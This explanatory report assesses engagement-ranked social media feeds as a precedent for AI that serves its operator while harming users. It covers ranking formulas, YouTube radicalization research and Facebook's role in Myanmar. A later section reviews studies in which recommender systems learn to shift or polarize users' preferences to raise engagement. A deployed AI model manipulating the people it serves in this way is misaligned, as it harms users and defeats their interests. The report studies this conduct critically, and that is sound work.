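# Engagement-ranked feeds as a precedent for AI that serves its operator: what the evidence shows

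## How an engagement-ranked feed works, and what it is said to prove about AI

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram or X. On the large platforms, a recommender system chooses and orders the posts, videos and accounts shown to each user. Most of these systems rank by engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. Writers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, use such feeds as a standard precedent. They treat them as an early, very large case of an AI system that did what its operator (the company running it) wanted but still left users and society worse off.

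### From candidate posts to a ranked list

Platforms rank posts partly because there are more than users can read. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced its ranking algorithm, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites this figure to argue that no mainstream platform could now offer only a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. He pieced together his account from the research literature, the companies' thin public documentation and internal Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

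The procedure is much the same across platforms. When a user opens the app, the software first collects candidate posts. X (formerly Twitter) draws them from two pools: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a similarity search matches to the user's history. It then drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked authors, according to documentation X (2026) released in May. On a typical platform, a few hundred candidates go on to the ranking stage.

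A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate post, how likely the user is to take each of several actions: like, reply, repost or follow the author, but also mute, block or report. It bases these estimates on past behaviour, which, as Narayanan puts it, roughly means how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this one. The predictions are poor for any single post but useful in aggregate. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

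The software then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

score(user, post) = Σ w(a) × P(a | user, post), summed over all actions a

Here P(a | user, post) is the predicted probability that this user takes action a on seeing this post, and w(a) is the weight for that action, which is negative for actions such as blocking. The model learns the probabilities from data. People at the company choose the weights, so the weights are one place where the operator's view of what matters affects the feed.

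Changing a single weight can change which post ranks first. In a hypothetical example, two posts compete for the top slot, and the company raises the weight on replies from 1 to 10 while keeping the weight on likes at 1.

| Post (invented figures) | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with reply weight 1 | Score with reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
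| A provocative political post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The political post overtakes the photo once the reply weight passes 5, even though the users, posts and predictions haven't changed. A negative weight can reverse this. If the model also predicts a 0.1% chance that the political post will be reported, and a report has a weight of −200, the post's score falls by 0.2 to 0.25, below the photo's.

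*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the weights that X published in August: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, not the number of times it has happened. X's developers added this correction to the code the next day, after some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so a small weight on it would barely affect the score. X then adjusts the totals, for instance by reducing the scores of further posts by the same author and multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. Facebook used its weights, which outsiders know from the leaked documents, in the same kind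 of formula.

Engineers choose among possible weights by testing them on live users. In an A/B test, a randomly selected group gets the changed feed while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares, for example, how many people in each group open the app on a given day. It keeps changes that raise the target metric. Over many tests, this process optimizes the feed for that metric, whether or not anybody planned the result. Most tests are also short, because six months is too long to wait for most decisions. Narayanan reports that in one of the rare long tests, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

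### How attention becomes revenue

Most users pay nothing for their feeds. The platform places ads between posts and charges advertisers for views or clicks, so its revenue is roughly the number of users, times the hours each spends, times the ads shown per hour, times the price of an ad. Ranking mainly affects the number of users and the hours they spend, though the record of what people click also helps the platform match ads to viewers, which raises the price. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academics and industry practitioners, adds that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers.

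Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. The company uses it as a stand-in for future revenue, which nobody can trace to the placement of a single post. Designers also treat it as a sign of what users value. It can fail in either role. It failed as a proxy for revenue in the notifications test, where the short-run change was in the wrong direction. Moehring and colleagues illustrate the other failure by quoting Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

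### The full-stack alignment argument

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by some thirty researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute, MIT, Oxford and elsewhere, draws a general lesson from cases like this. Much alignment research asks whether an AI system does what its operator or user intends. The paper argues that success on that question guarantees little, because AI systems work within companies, and companies within markets. If a company's goals conflict with other people's, an operator-aligned system, one that reliably pursues what the operator wants whether or not that is good for anyone else, will only extend the conflict. The paper's first example is recommender systems tuned to engagement. It also describes hypothetical cases of trading bots that keep to the letter of financial regulation while exploiting its gaps, and of autonomous corporations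 run by AI for shareholder profit.

Their diagram follows a user's wish for meaningful connection up through the layers. In the recommender system it becomes engagement metrics, in the company it becomes daily active users (the number of people who use the app on a given day), and in the market it becomes quarterly revenue. Each step loses information. A reply to a sick friend and a reply to an insult both count as replies, and a daily count of users records neither. Incentives run the other way, from the revenue target down to the choice of weights. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, a plainer summary, stresses that all this can happen even when every component is "working" as intended. Correction comes late because regulation and democratic feedback take years, while the technology changes much faster.

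The argument's logic is hard to fault, but its conclusion is fairly modest. One possible counterexample, such as a burglar with an obedient robot, is enough to show that operator alignment cannot guarantee good outcomes. The feeds are needed as evidence that bad outcomes also occur with lawful companies and ordinary products, at the scale of whole societies. Edelman and colleagues offer little evidence of their own for this. They connect engagement ranking to compulsive scrolling, political "hyper-polarization" and declining mental health in a single sentence with seventeen citations. That is normal for a position paper, but the cited evidence still has to be assessed.

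### Four claims in one precedent

The precedent rests on four claims, and a given platform can bear out some of them and not others:

- Fidelity: the feed reliably pursued what its operator wanted.
- Divergence: what the operator wanted departed from the interests of users or of other people.
- Harm: pursuing it left people measurably worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- Transfer: the same will hold for newer AI systems.

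A feed can fail to do what its operator wants, although accounts that say social media proved earlier warnings right tend to assume fidelity. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) calls clickbait one of the earliest recognized examples of recommender misalignment. Systems that ranked by expected clicks favored attention-grabbing titles over good articles, and designers responded by adding other signals, such as the time a reader spends on the page. The software maximized its objective, but the company did not like the result. Such a case is a precedent for badly chosen objectives, which the operator has its own reasons to fix. The full-stack argument depends on cases in which the operator saw the results and kept the feed because it served the business. Fidelity is also in doubt if, as Narayanan believes, engineers have very little control over the effects of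 their recommendation algorithms.

Showing that engagement diverges from people's interests requires a measure of those interests other than clicks. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes one attempt. Researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values, scored the posts in each user's algorithmic feed and in the feed of accounts the user follows, and found that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with the user's values. This shows a gap between engagement and stated values, but it is less certain that engagement also diverges from users' interests, because people can benefit from reading things they disagree with, and the researchers themselves do not want feeds that only repeat users' own views.

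Whether an engagement-ranked feed harms users depends on whether it is compared with a chronological feed, a different ranking, or no platform at all. The literature often conflates these comparisons. A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen users to leave a platform for some weeks and compares them with those who stay. This measures the effect of the whole product, including access to friends and photographs, so it cannot isolate the effect of the ranking.

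Evidence about feeds alone cannot settle whether the precedent applies to AI. A feed selects among posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot composes its own text, and a company that sells subscriptions does not gain from an extra hour of use the way one that sells advertising does. The closest similarity may be that some chatbots, like feeds, are trained on users' momentary approval.

### Why free choice does not settle the matter

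A platform can reply that billions of people choose to use its product, and that they would probably not do so if it made them worse off. In an ordinary market, their choice is decent evidence for that claim. To rebut it, a critic has to identify a market distortion, meaning a case in which profit-seeking leaves people worse off than another feasible arrangement would.

One candidate is a self-control problem, in which people consume more of something than they would choose on reflection. Stray and colleagues note that many people report watching more television than they think they should have, and that some social media users behave similarly. This harms the user, and a tool that lets users limit their own use, such as a time limit they cannot easily lift, might help. Economists have modelled the problem formally, and the research on Instagram and teenagers also addresses it.

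An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. For example, navigation software that helps drivers by sending them through a quiet street burdens the people who live there. A feed might do the same if it spread election rumours to people who enjoy them, while the damage fell on everyone who lives with the result. A survey of user satisfaction would not detect this damage, because the users are satisfied.

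Users may also stay only because others do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every pupil in a class would be 10 points happier if nobody used an app, but a pupil who quit alone would be 20 points less happy because they would miss everyone's plans. They would all stay, even though they would all vote to shut the app down. Heavy use would not be evidence that the app benefits the class, and an experiment that removed one pupil at a time would make the app look valuable.

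### What each kind of evidence can establish

A leaked document shows what people inside a company measured, knew or proposed at a certain date. This is direct evidence about fidelity and divergence, but weaker evidence about harm, because an internal slide may rest on a survey with no comparison group, and whoever leaked the files also selected them. The documents are also limited in time, since few of Haugen's files on the ranking formula date from after the first half of 2020.

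Published code also shows a design but not its effects, and it may be incomplete. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called an earlier release by X "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X disclosed much more in its August release but still withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict rule violations, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

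An audit tests a recommender system from the outside, using automated accounts or recorded user data. It can establish what the system shows to whom, as the Stanford comparison of feeds did, but not how the posts affect the people who read them.

The best tool for measuring how a feed affects its users is a randomized experiment. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups are otherwise alike on average, and the treatment caused any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce. The finding holds only for the people and weeks studied. It also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, and Narayanan points out that collective harms violate this assumption. If ranking degrades a country's politics, it does so for the control group too, and the measured difference is near zero. An experiment that changes feeds one user at a time can therefore miss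 network-wide effects, which appear only when the feeds of many connected people change together.

A verdict settles a legal question about particular parties. In an American civil case, the jury usually decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, based on the evidence the judge admitted, and a higher court may overturn the result. A finding that an app injured one plaintiff does not show how the app affects teenagers in general. A settlement establishes even less, because companies commonly settle without admitting fault. Litigation can still help researchers by making internal documents public.

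Experimental results are often reported in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. One such outcome is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. Surveys commonly measure warmth from 0 to 100, so a person who gives their own party 75 and the other 25 has a gap of 50. If the gaps in a sample had an SD of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD would be 2.5 points. For an outcome with a bell-shaped spread, 0.1 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and 0.5 SD to about the 69th.

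Every estimate also has a margin of error, which researchers usually report as a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose one experiment finds an effect of 0.02 SD with an interval from −0.03 to 0.07, and another finds the same effect with an interval from −0.30 to 0.34. Newspapers might report both as "no effect", but only the first result makes a large average effect implausible. The second is compatible with both serious harm and substantial benefit. Even a narrow interval around a small number describes only the average effect, which can be near zero when a small group of users is severely harmed.

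## YouTube: watch time and the question of radicalization

YouTube has published more than most platforms about what its recommender system maximizes. It is also the platform most often accused of gradually leading people to extremism through its recommendations.

### From views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its recommendations to drive views. A view started with a click, so uploaders learned to attract clicks with misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a September 2012 post for video creators, YouTube conceded that this had rewarded videos people clicked on and then abandoned. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who worked on the system for over a decade, gave an example in a 2021 post for YouTube. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and each time finds somebody in a bedroom talking about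 the match, but the old system would have counted each of those views as a success.

In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favor watch time, and it later did the same with search. It wanted suggestions that raised viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". A creator therefore gained nothing by shortening a video so that more people finished it.

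According to Goodrow, views fell by 20% immediately. Total viewing time rose, and The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) cites a report that it then grew by 50% a year for three years. YouTube had accepted a large drop in its old metric to get more of what it wanted, which is good evidence for fidelity, the claim that the system pursued its operator's goal. In the 2012 post, YouTube also listed revenue for video makers among the benefits. It justified the change to viewers by inferring that people who watch more YouTube are happier with what they find there. Most later criticism of YouTube disputes that inference.

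### How the published systems worked

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system in which one neural network selects candidate videos and a second ranks them. The first uses a user's viewing and search history to predict which of millions of videos they will watch next. The second uses hundreds of features, and the most important describe the user's past interactions with the same video and similar ones.

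The second network predicts expected watch time rather than the chance of a click. The engineers trained it on past impressions, meaning occasions on which a user saw a video's thumbnail. An impression that led to a click counts in proportion to the time watched, and one that did not counts once. The network learns the ratio of the two totals:

odds = total watch time ÷ number of impressions without a click

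When clicks are rare, this score is close to the average watch time per impression. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each (the figures are invented). The first gets 100 clicks and each viewer watches for half a minute, for a total of 50 minutes. The second gets 40 clicks and each viewer watches for eight minutes, for a total of 320 minutes. A system that ranks by clicks puts the first video higher, while the 2016 system gives the second a score six times as high. This solves the clickbait problem, but the formula doesn't include whether the video is accurate or whether the viewer is glad to have watched it.

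Google's next published step was reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, treat each recommendation as an action and give it credit for what happens afterwards:

R(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Here r is the immediate reward, which is zero if the user ignores the video, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over 4 to 10 hours, so a video can be credited with what the user watches later that day as well as its own viewing time.

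Most of the paper deals with a bias in the data. The software learns from logs of what earlier versions recommended, so a video they promoted heavily has many recorded successes and gets promoted again. To correct for this, the engineers multiply each example by π/β, the probability that the new system would choose the video divided by the probability that the old ones did. If these are 2% and 0.5%, the example counts four times. A further multiplier, K(1 − π)^(K−1), accounts for users seeing a page of K videos rather than one. With K at 16, it is near 16 for a video the system rarely picks, but only about 0.08 once the probability reaches 30%. Training therefore does little to promote a video that is already likely to appear, which leaves room for others.

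In live tests, the first correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most-recommended videos. Watch time did not change significantly, but people viewed 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that viewers were enjoying themselves more. The second correction raised watch time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%, which they also interpreted as a better experience. They had no measure of enjoyment apart from engagement, so they could interpret either result as an improvement.

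### Satisfaction surveys and the 2019 change

YouTube eventually added a measure of whether users value the time they spend watching. It asks some users to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so the company trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings and checks it against answers it has held back. KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) summarizes another Google system, also from 2019, that predicts engagement (clicks and time spent) and satisfaction (likes and dismissals) separately. The engineers did not disclose exactly how they combine the two, and critics at Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, maintain that engagement still comes first.

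Surveys can show that someone regrets an evening of watching random videos, but not that a satisfied viewer has come to believe something false. Arab News reported this concern when YouTube introduced survey-based ranking. Goodrow concedes that a person may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which YouTube still does not want to recommend.

YouTube responded by overriding the engagement and satisfaction signals for some videos. In January 2019 it announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so, and of harmful misinformation such as fake miracle cures. The change began in the United States and, by YouTube's estimate, affected less than 1% of videos. These videos stayed on the site, where subscribers and people who searched for them could still find them. Human evaluators rate a sample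 of videos, and a model trained on their ratings assesses the rest.

By December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* claimed a 70% average drop in the time Americans spent watching this material through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with January. It leaves out viewing through subscriptions, search and links from other sites, and YouTube published neither the underlying hours nor a list of the videos. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) offers a partial outside check. It followed recommendations from more than a thousand popular news and information channels and found that conspiracy videos had become about 40% less common in those recommendations since the announcement. YouTube measured viewing time and the study measured how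 often the videos were recommended, so the two figures do not conflict, and both point to a real reduction.

It is less clear whether the change supports divergence, the claim that the operator's goal departed from other people's interests. Goodrow argues that YouTube's goal never did. He says that borderline videos are not unusually engaging, that advertisers avoid them, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after the company demoted tabloid-style content. If he is right, YouTube was recommending this material against its own interest, and the episode is a precedent for AI that pursues a badly chosen objective, not for AI that serves its operator well. But this evidence all comes from YouTube. Current and former employees told The New York Times that in the years of fastest growth executives rarely considered whether the system was spreading extreme content. Such indifference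 would be enough for divergence, even if YouTube did not profit from the harm.

### The rabbit hole claim

The best-known early statement of the charge that YouTube radicalizes its viewers is *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, an opinion article by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2018). While she was researching Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube in 2016, the site began to recommend white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on a second account, it recommended left-wing conspiracy theories. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Tufekci inferred that the algorithm recommended content more extreme than what people started with because they were drawn to it, and that Google sold more advertising as a result.

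A year later, The New York Times illustrated the theory with the case of Caleb Cain, a college dropout from West Virginia who gave the paper his YouTube history of more than 12,000 videos. His turn to the far right began in late 2014, when YouTube recommended a self-help video by a talk show host with far-right views. Within two years, he was watching mostly far-right channels. From 2018 his recommendations also included left-wing creators who imitated the style of the right, and they helped change his mind again. His history makes it credible that recommendations contributed to both changes in his views, but it can't show how common such cases are or what he would have watched on a site without recommendations.

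The radicalization claim has three parts that could be true or false separately: that recommendations grow more extreme as a user follows them, that real users follow them that far, and that watching the videos changes what people believe. Researchers have tested all three, mostly using different data for each.

### What the studies found

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019, conference version 2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined whether users moved toward more extreme channels. They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments, then traced where the same users commented from year to year. They sorted the channels into mainstream media, the "Intellectual Dark Web" (a loose group of academics and podcast hosts), the "alt-lite" (right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists) and the alt-right. Commenters consistently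 moved from the milder communities to the more extreme ones, and many of those on alt-right channels had earlier commented only on milder ones.

The comments show that people moved toward the far right but not why, because someone who did so for reasons other than YouTube's recommendations would leave the same trail. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web. Alt-right videos could be reached only through channel recommendations, not through the next-video recommendations that are central to the rabbit hole story. The recommendations were collected without personal viewing histories, so the data may have missed what a user like Cain would have seen. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) also worked without personalization and found that recommendations favored mainstream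 media over fringe channels. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) cites their result as a sign that rabbit hole effects had declined.

Browsing records show more directly what ordinary people watch. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used records from a representative panel of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Viewers of far-right channels were a small and stable share of YouTube's news viewers. They tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web, which suggests that they were already interested in it when they came to YouTube. "Anti-woke" channels grew steadily, but the researchers found no clear evidence that these channels acted as a gateway to the far right or that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing.

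*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys with 2020 browsing data from 1,181 Americans. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The audience was concentrated among people who had already scored high on racial or gender resentment. They mostly arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, and people who did not subscribe rarely saw or followed recommendations for these channels. The finding is strong evidence about 2020 but weak evidence about how the audience formed, because someone whom recommendations had led to an extremist channel in 2016 would appear in this data as a resentful subscriber.

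Researchers can hold the user's behaviour fixed by using automated accounts. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 of them on videos of a given political slant, then had them follow recommendations (*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, 2023). The accounts received videos that matched their slant, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as they followed more recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme, but a growing share came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, including alt-right and QAnon conspiracy channels. That share never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, although over 36% of accounts received at least one such video.

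A real person's viewing history mixes their own choices with the recommender's, and an account that always follows recommendations doesn't behave like a real person. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) separated the recommender's influence from the user's choices. Each bot first replayed a real user's viewing history. Some bots then watched the videos the user chose next, while others followed recommendations by a fixed rule. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, though the homepage adjusted more slowly.

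Other audits differ on which way YouTube's recommendations lean politically. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) had 527 users follow recommendations from their own accounts and found mild echo chambers and a slight average pull to the right. Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts and found that recommendations pulled them away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right. The two studies measured ideology differently, and neither found that recommendations routinely led to extremist videos.

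*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the videos change people's opinions. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They randomly assigned participants to balanced or slanted recommendations, using videos and recommendations taken from YouTube. Slanted recommendations affected what people watched but had little detectable effect on their views about policy. The researchers acknowledge that an academic experiment of this kind can only detect effects above a certain size. The exposure was also short, so the effects of watching for years, as Cain did, remain untested.

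More recent work addresses narrower questions. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) examines how tracking on other websites influences the political videos and misinformation that YouTube recommends. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines asymmetries in news recommendations during France's 2022 presidential campaign. Both papers study recommendations, so neither can establish whether viewers' beliefs change.

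The data from Chen and Nyhan, Haroon, Brown, Ibrahim and Liu, and the counterfactual bots all come from after YouTube began to demote borderline videos, which limits what they show about the original accusation. The system could have been harmful before 2019 and then been repaired. Only the browsing panel and Ribeiro's comments include data from the period that Tufekci and Cain described. The panel is evidence against a large effect on the population from 2016 on, but it records what people opened, not what YouTube offered them, and it begins four years after the switch to watch time. YouTube's own logs could supply the missing data. Company officials told The New York Times that in internal tests, recommendations were more moderate after an extreme video, but they declined to share the data.

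### Do recommenders learn to change their users?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a more theoretical argument against these systems in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that software built to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing users so that they become more predictable, as well as by finding what they like, and that people with extreme political views may be more predictable in what they click on. Nobody at the company has to intend this change, and the software can learn which sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks without any concept of politics or of a human mind.

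An example with invented numbers shows when a recommender would gain by changing a user's tastes. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of moderate videos and 30% of extreme ones, but after seeing ten extreme videos comes to like them and clicks on 80%. Over ten recommendations, moderate videos get 5 clicks on average and extreme ones get 3. Over a hundred, moderate videos get 50 and extreme ones get 75, with 3 from the first ten and 72 from the rest. The extreme strategy moves ahead at the seventeenth recommendation. A system that maximizes total clicks over a long period would choose it, if it had the data to discover the pattern. A system that maximizes only the next click never would, because the user is at first more likely to click on a moderate video. The system gains only if the user reliably clicks on something, since a user who predictably ignores every video gives it no clicks.

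Several groups have modeled this mechanism formally. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change the population their future data come from. In its simple test, similar to a prisoner's dilemma, an action lowers the immediate reward but improves the situation at the next step. A learner meant to maximize only immediate reward should not take that action. Some learners avoided it until the researchers added an outer loop that compared several copies and kept the more successful ones, and then they began to take it. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong learners with such a loop also did better by changing their users. Companies already run something like an outer loop when they compare versions of a feed in A/B tests and keep whichever raises engagement. A model that predicts only the next watch,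 like the first stage of YouTube's 2016 system, could therefore be subject to the same selection.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender of political content. Their algorithm consistently learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations, then served them the content they had come to prefer. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues looked for a remedy. They trained a model on past interactions to forecast, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then penalized changes outside a range considered safe, which could be based, for example, on how preferences would have developed without the recommender's interference. In simulation, this avoided manipulation while keeping some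 engagement.

These papers show that an incentive to shift users' preferences exists, and that ordinary algorithms can learn to act on it when users respond as the model assumes. But the researchers wrote the rule for how preferences shift in each simulation, so the results don't show whether real users can be influenced so easily. Liu's experiments suggest that an evening's recommendations do not change users' politics much.

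The closest thing to evidence that a deployed system steers its users' preferences is a remark by Minmin Chen, the lead author of the reinforcement-learning paper. In a 2019 talk obtained by The New York Times, she said that the system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of offering them more of what they already knew. The newspaper called the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine". But in her paper, a user's "state" is a list of numbers that summarizes recent activity, and it changes whenever someone watches a video on a new subject. A YouTube spokesman said that the purpose was to counter a bias towards popular videos, which matches the published method. The system's reward also covered only a period of hours, whereas a change in political outlook would presumably take weeks or months to increase that reward. This system is therefore unlikely to have radicalized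 users in a way that looked deliberate, but the evidence does not rule out smaller shifts in taste within a day, or slower ones that emerge from repeated retraining and testing.

No published study appears to have shown that a deployed recommender learned to change its users because changed users were more profitable. The best test, which no one has run, would randomly assign users to systems that maximize engagement over an hour, a day or a month, and track their interests and opinions through surveys outside the feed. If the hypothesis is right, the systems with longer horizons should change people more, and in directions that make them easier to engage. Only the platforms can run this experiment at the necessary scale.

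## Facebook in Myanmar: the gravest allegation

Critics accuse Facebook of contributing to a genocide in Myanmar, the most serious harm anyone has attributed to an engagement-ranked feed.

### How Facebook became the internet in Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar were online before 2014, when foreign companies began selling cheap mobile connections. By 2018 an estimated 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). One reason may be that many phones came with the app already installed. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a US appeals court ruling in a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees, describes the company's partnerships with telecommunications firms to do this. United Nations investigators wrote that for most users, Facebook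 "is the Internet".

Moderation grew far more slowly. Steve Stecklow reported for Reuters in August 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese. The refugees also allege that users could post in Burmese but had to use an English interface to report a post. If so, many users who understood a call for violence could not easily report it.

### The violence of 2017

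The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. Successive governments treated them as foreigners and left most of them stateless. On 25 August 2017 an armed Rohingya group, ARSA, attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 members of the security forces. Within hours, the army began attacking Rohingya villages across northern Rakhine.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) draws on 875 interviews with victims and witnesses. Soldiers shot villagers as they fled, burned people alive in their houses and raped women and girls on a massive scale. The investigators considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Satellite images and witnesses confirmed that at least 392 villages were partly or totally destroyed. Nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh by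 August 2018.

In November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before held a state responsible for that crime, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). The court hears disputes between states, so Facebook was not a party. The court rejected a separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide, the news site The Thaiger reported. That claim concerned the state's conduct and a narrow legal category of speech, so its rejection does not clear Facebook.

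The persecution of the Rohingya is much older than Facebook. Myanmar expelled large numbers of them in the 1970s and 1990s. In 2012, when few people in the country had internet access, a political party, monks' organizations and several officials led a hate campaign through publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. The violence that followed displaced more than 140,000 people. The UN Human Rights Council's mission also found signs that the 2017 violence was planned, since the army had flown in reinforcements and armed local men before ARSA attacked.

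Soldiers acting on orders would probably have attacked even without Facebook. Posts may still have drawn in the Rakhine civilians who joined the looting and killing, or made the campaign popular enough that the army faced no political consequences for it.

### Hosting, removal and ranking

Facebook could have contributed by hosting hateful posts, failing to remove them or ranking them above other posts. Only ranking would make Myanmar a precedent for harm caused by an optimizing system. On 2 September 2017, the commander-in-chief used his Facebook page to call "the Bengali problem" an "unfinished job", but this doesn't by itself show that ranking caused harm, because his followers could have read the post in a chronological feed too.

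In March 2018 the UN mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's written report that August was more cautious. In its one paragraph on Facebook's role, which doesn't mention ranking, the mission called the platform a useful instrument for people spreading hate and the company's response slow and ineffective, and asked for an independent examination of how far posts led to real-world violence. The mission also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

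Facebook commissioned and paid for *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) by BSR, a consultancy that kept editorial control. BSR's summary, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), stressed users' limited digital literacy and a minority who wanted to incite offline violence. It concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite such violence. In that conclusion, BSR attributed nothing to ranking. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, complained that the assessment "neatly sidesteps difficult questions" that the UN mission had raised.

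On the day the UN report came out, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act" (Opinio Juris, *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, 2018). In November, Facebook's Alex Warofka agreed with BSR that the company "can and should do more" and described investments in staff and technology (Warofka, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, 2018). Facebook (2018) reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year, and said it was preserving data for investigators. In these statements, Facebook admitted shortcomings in its moderation but did not concede that ranking contributed to the violence.

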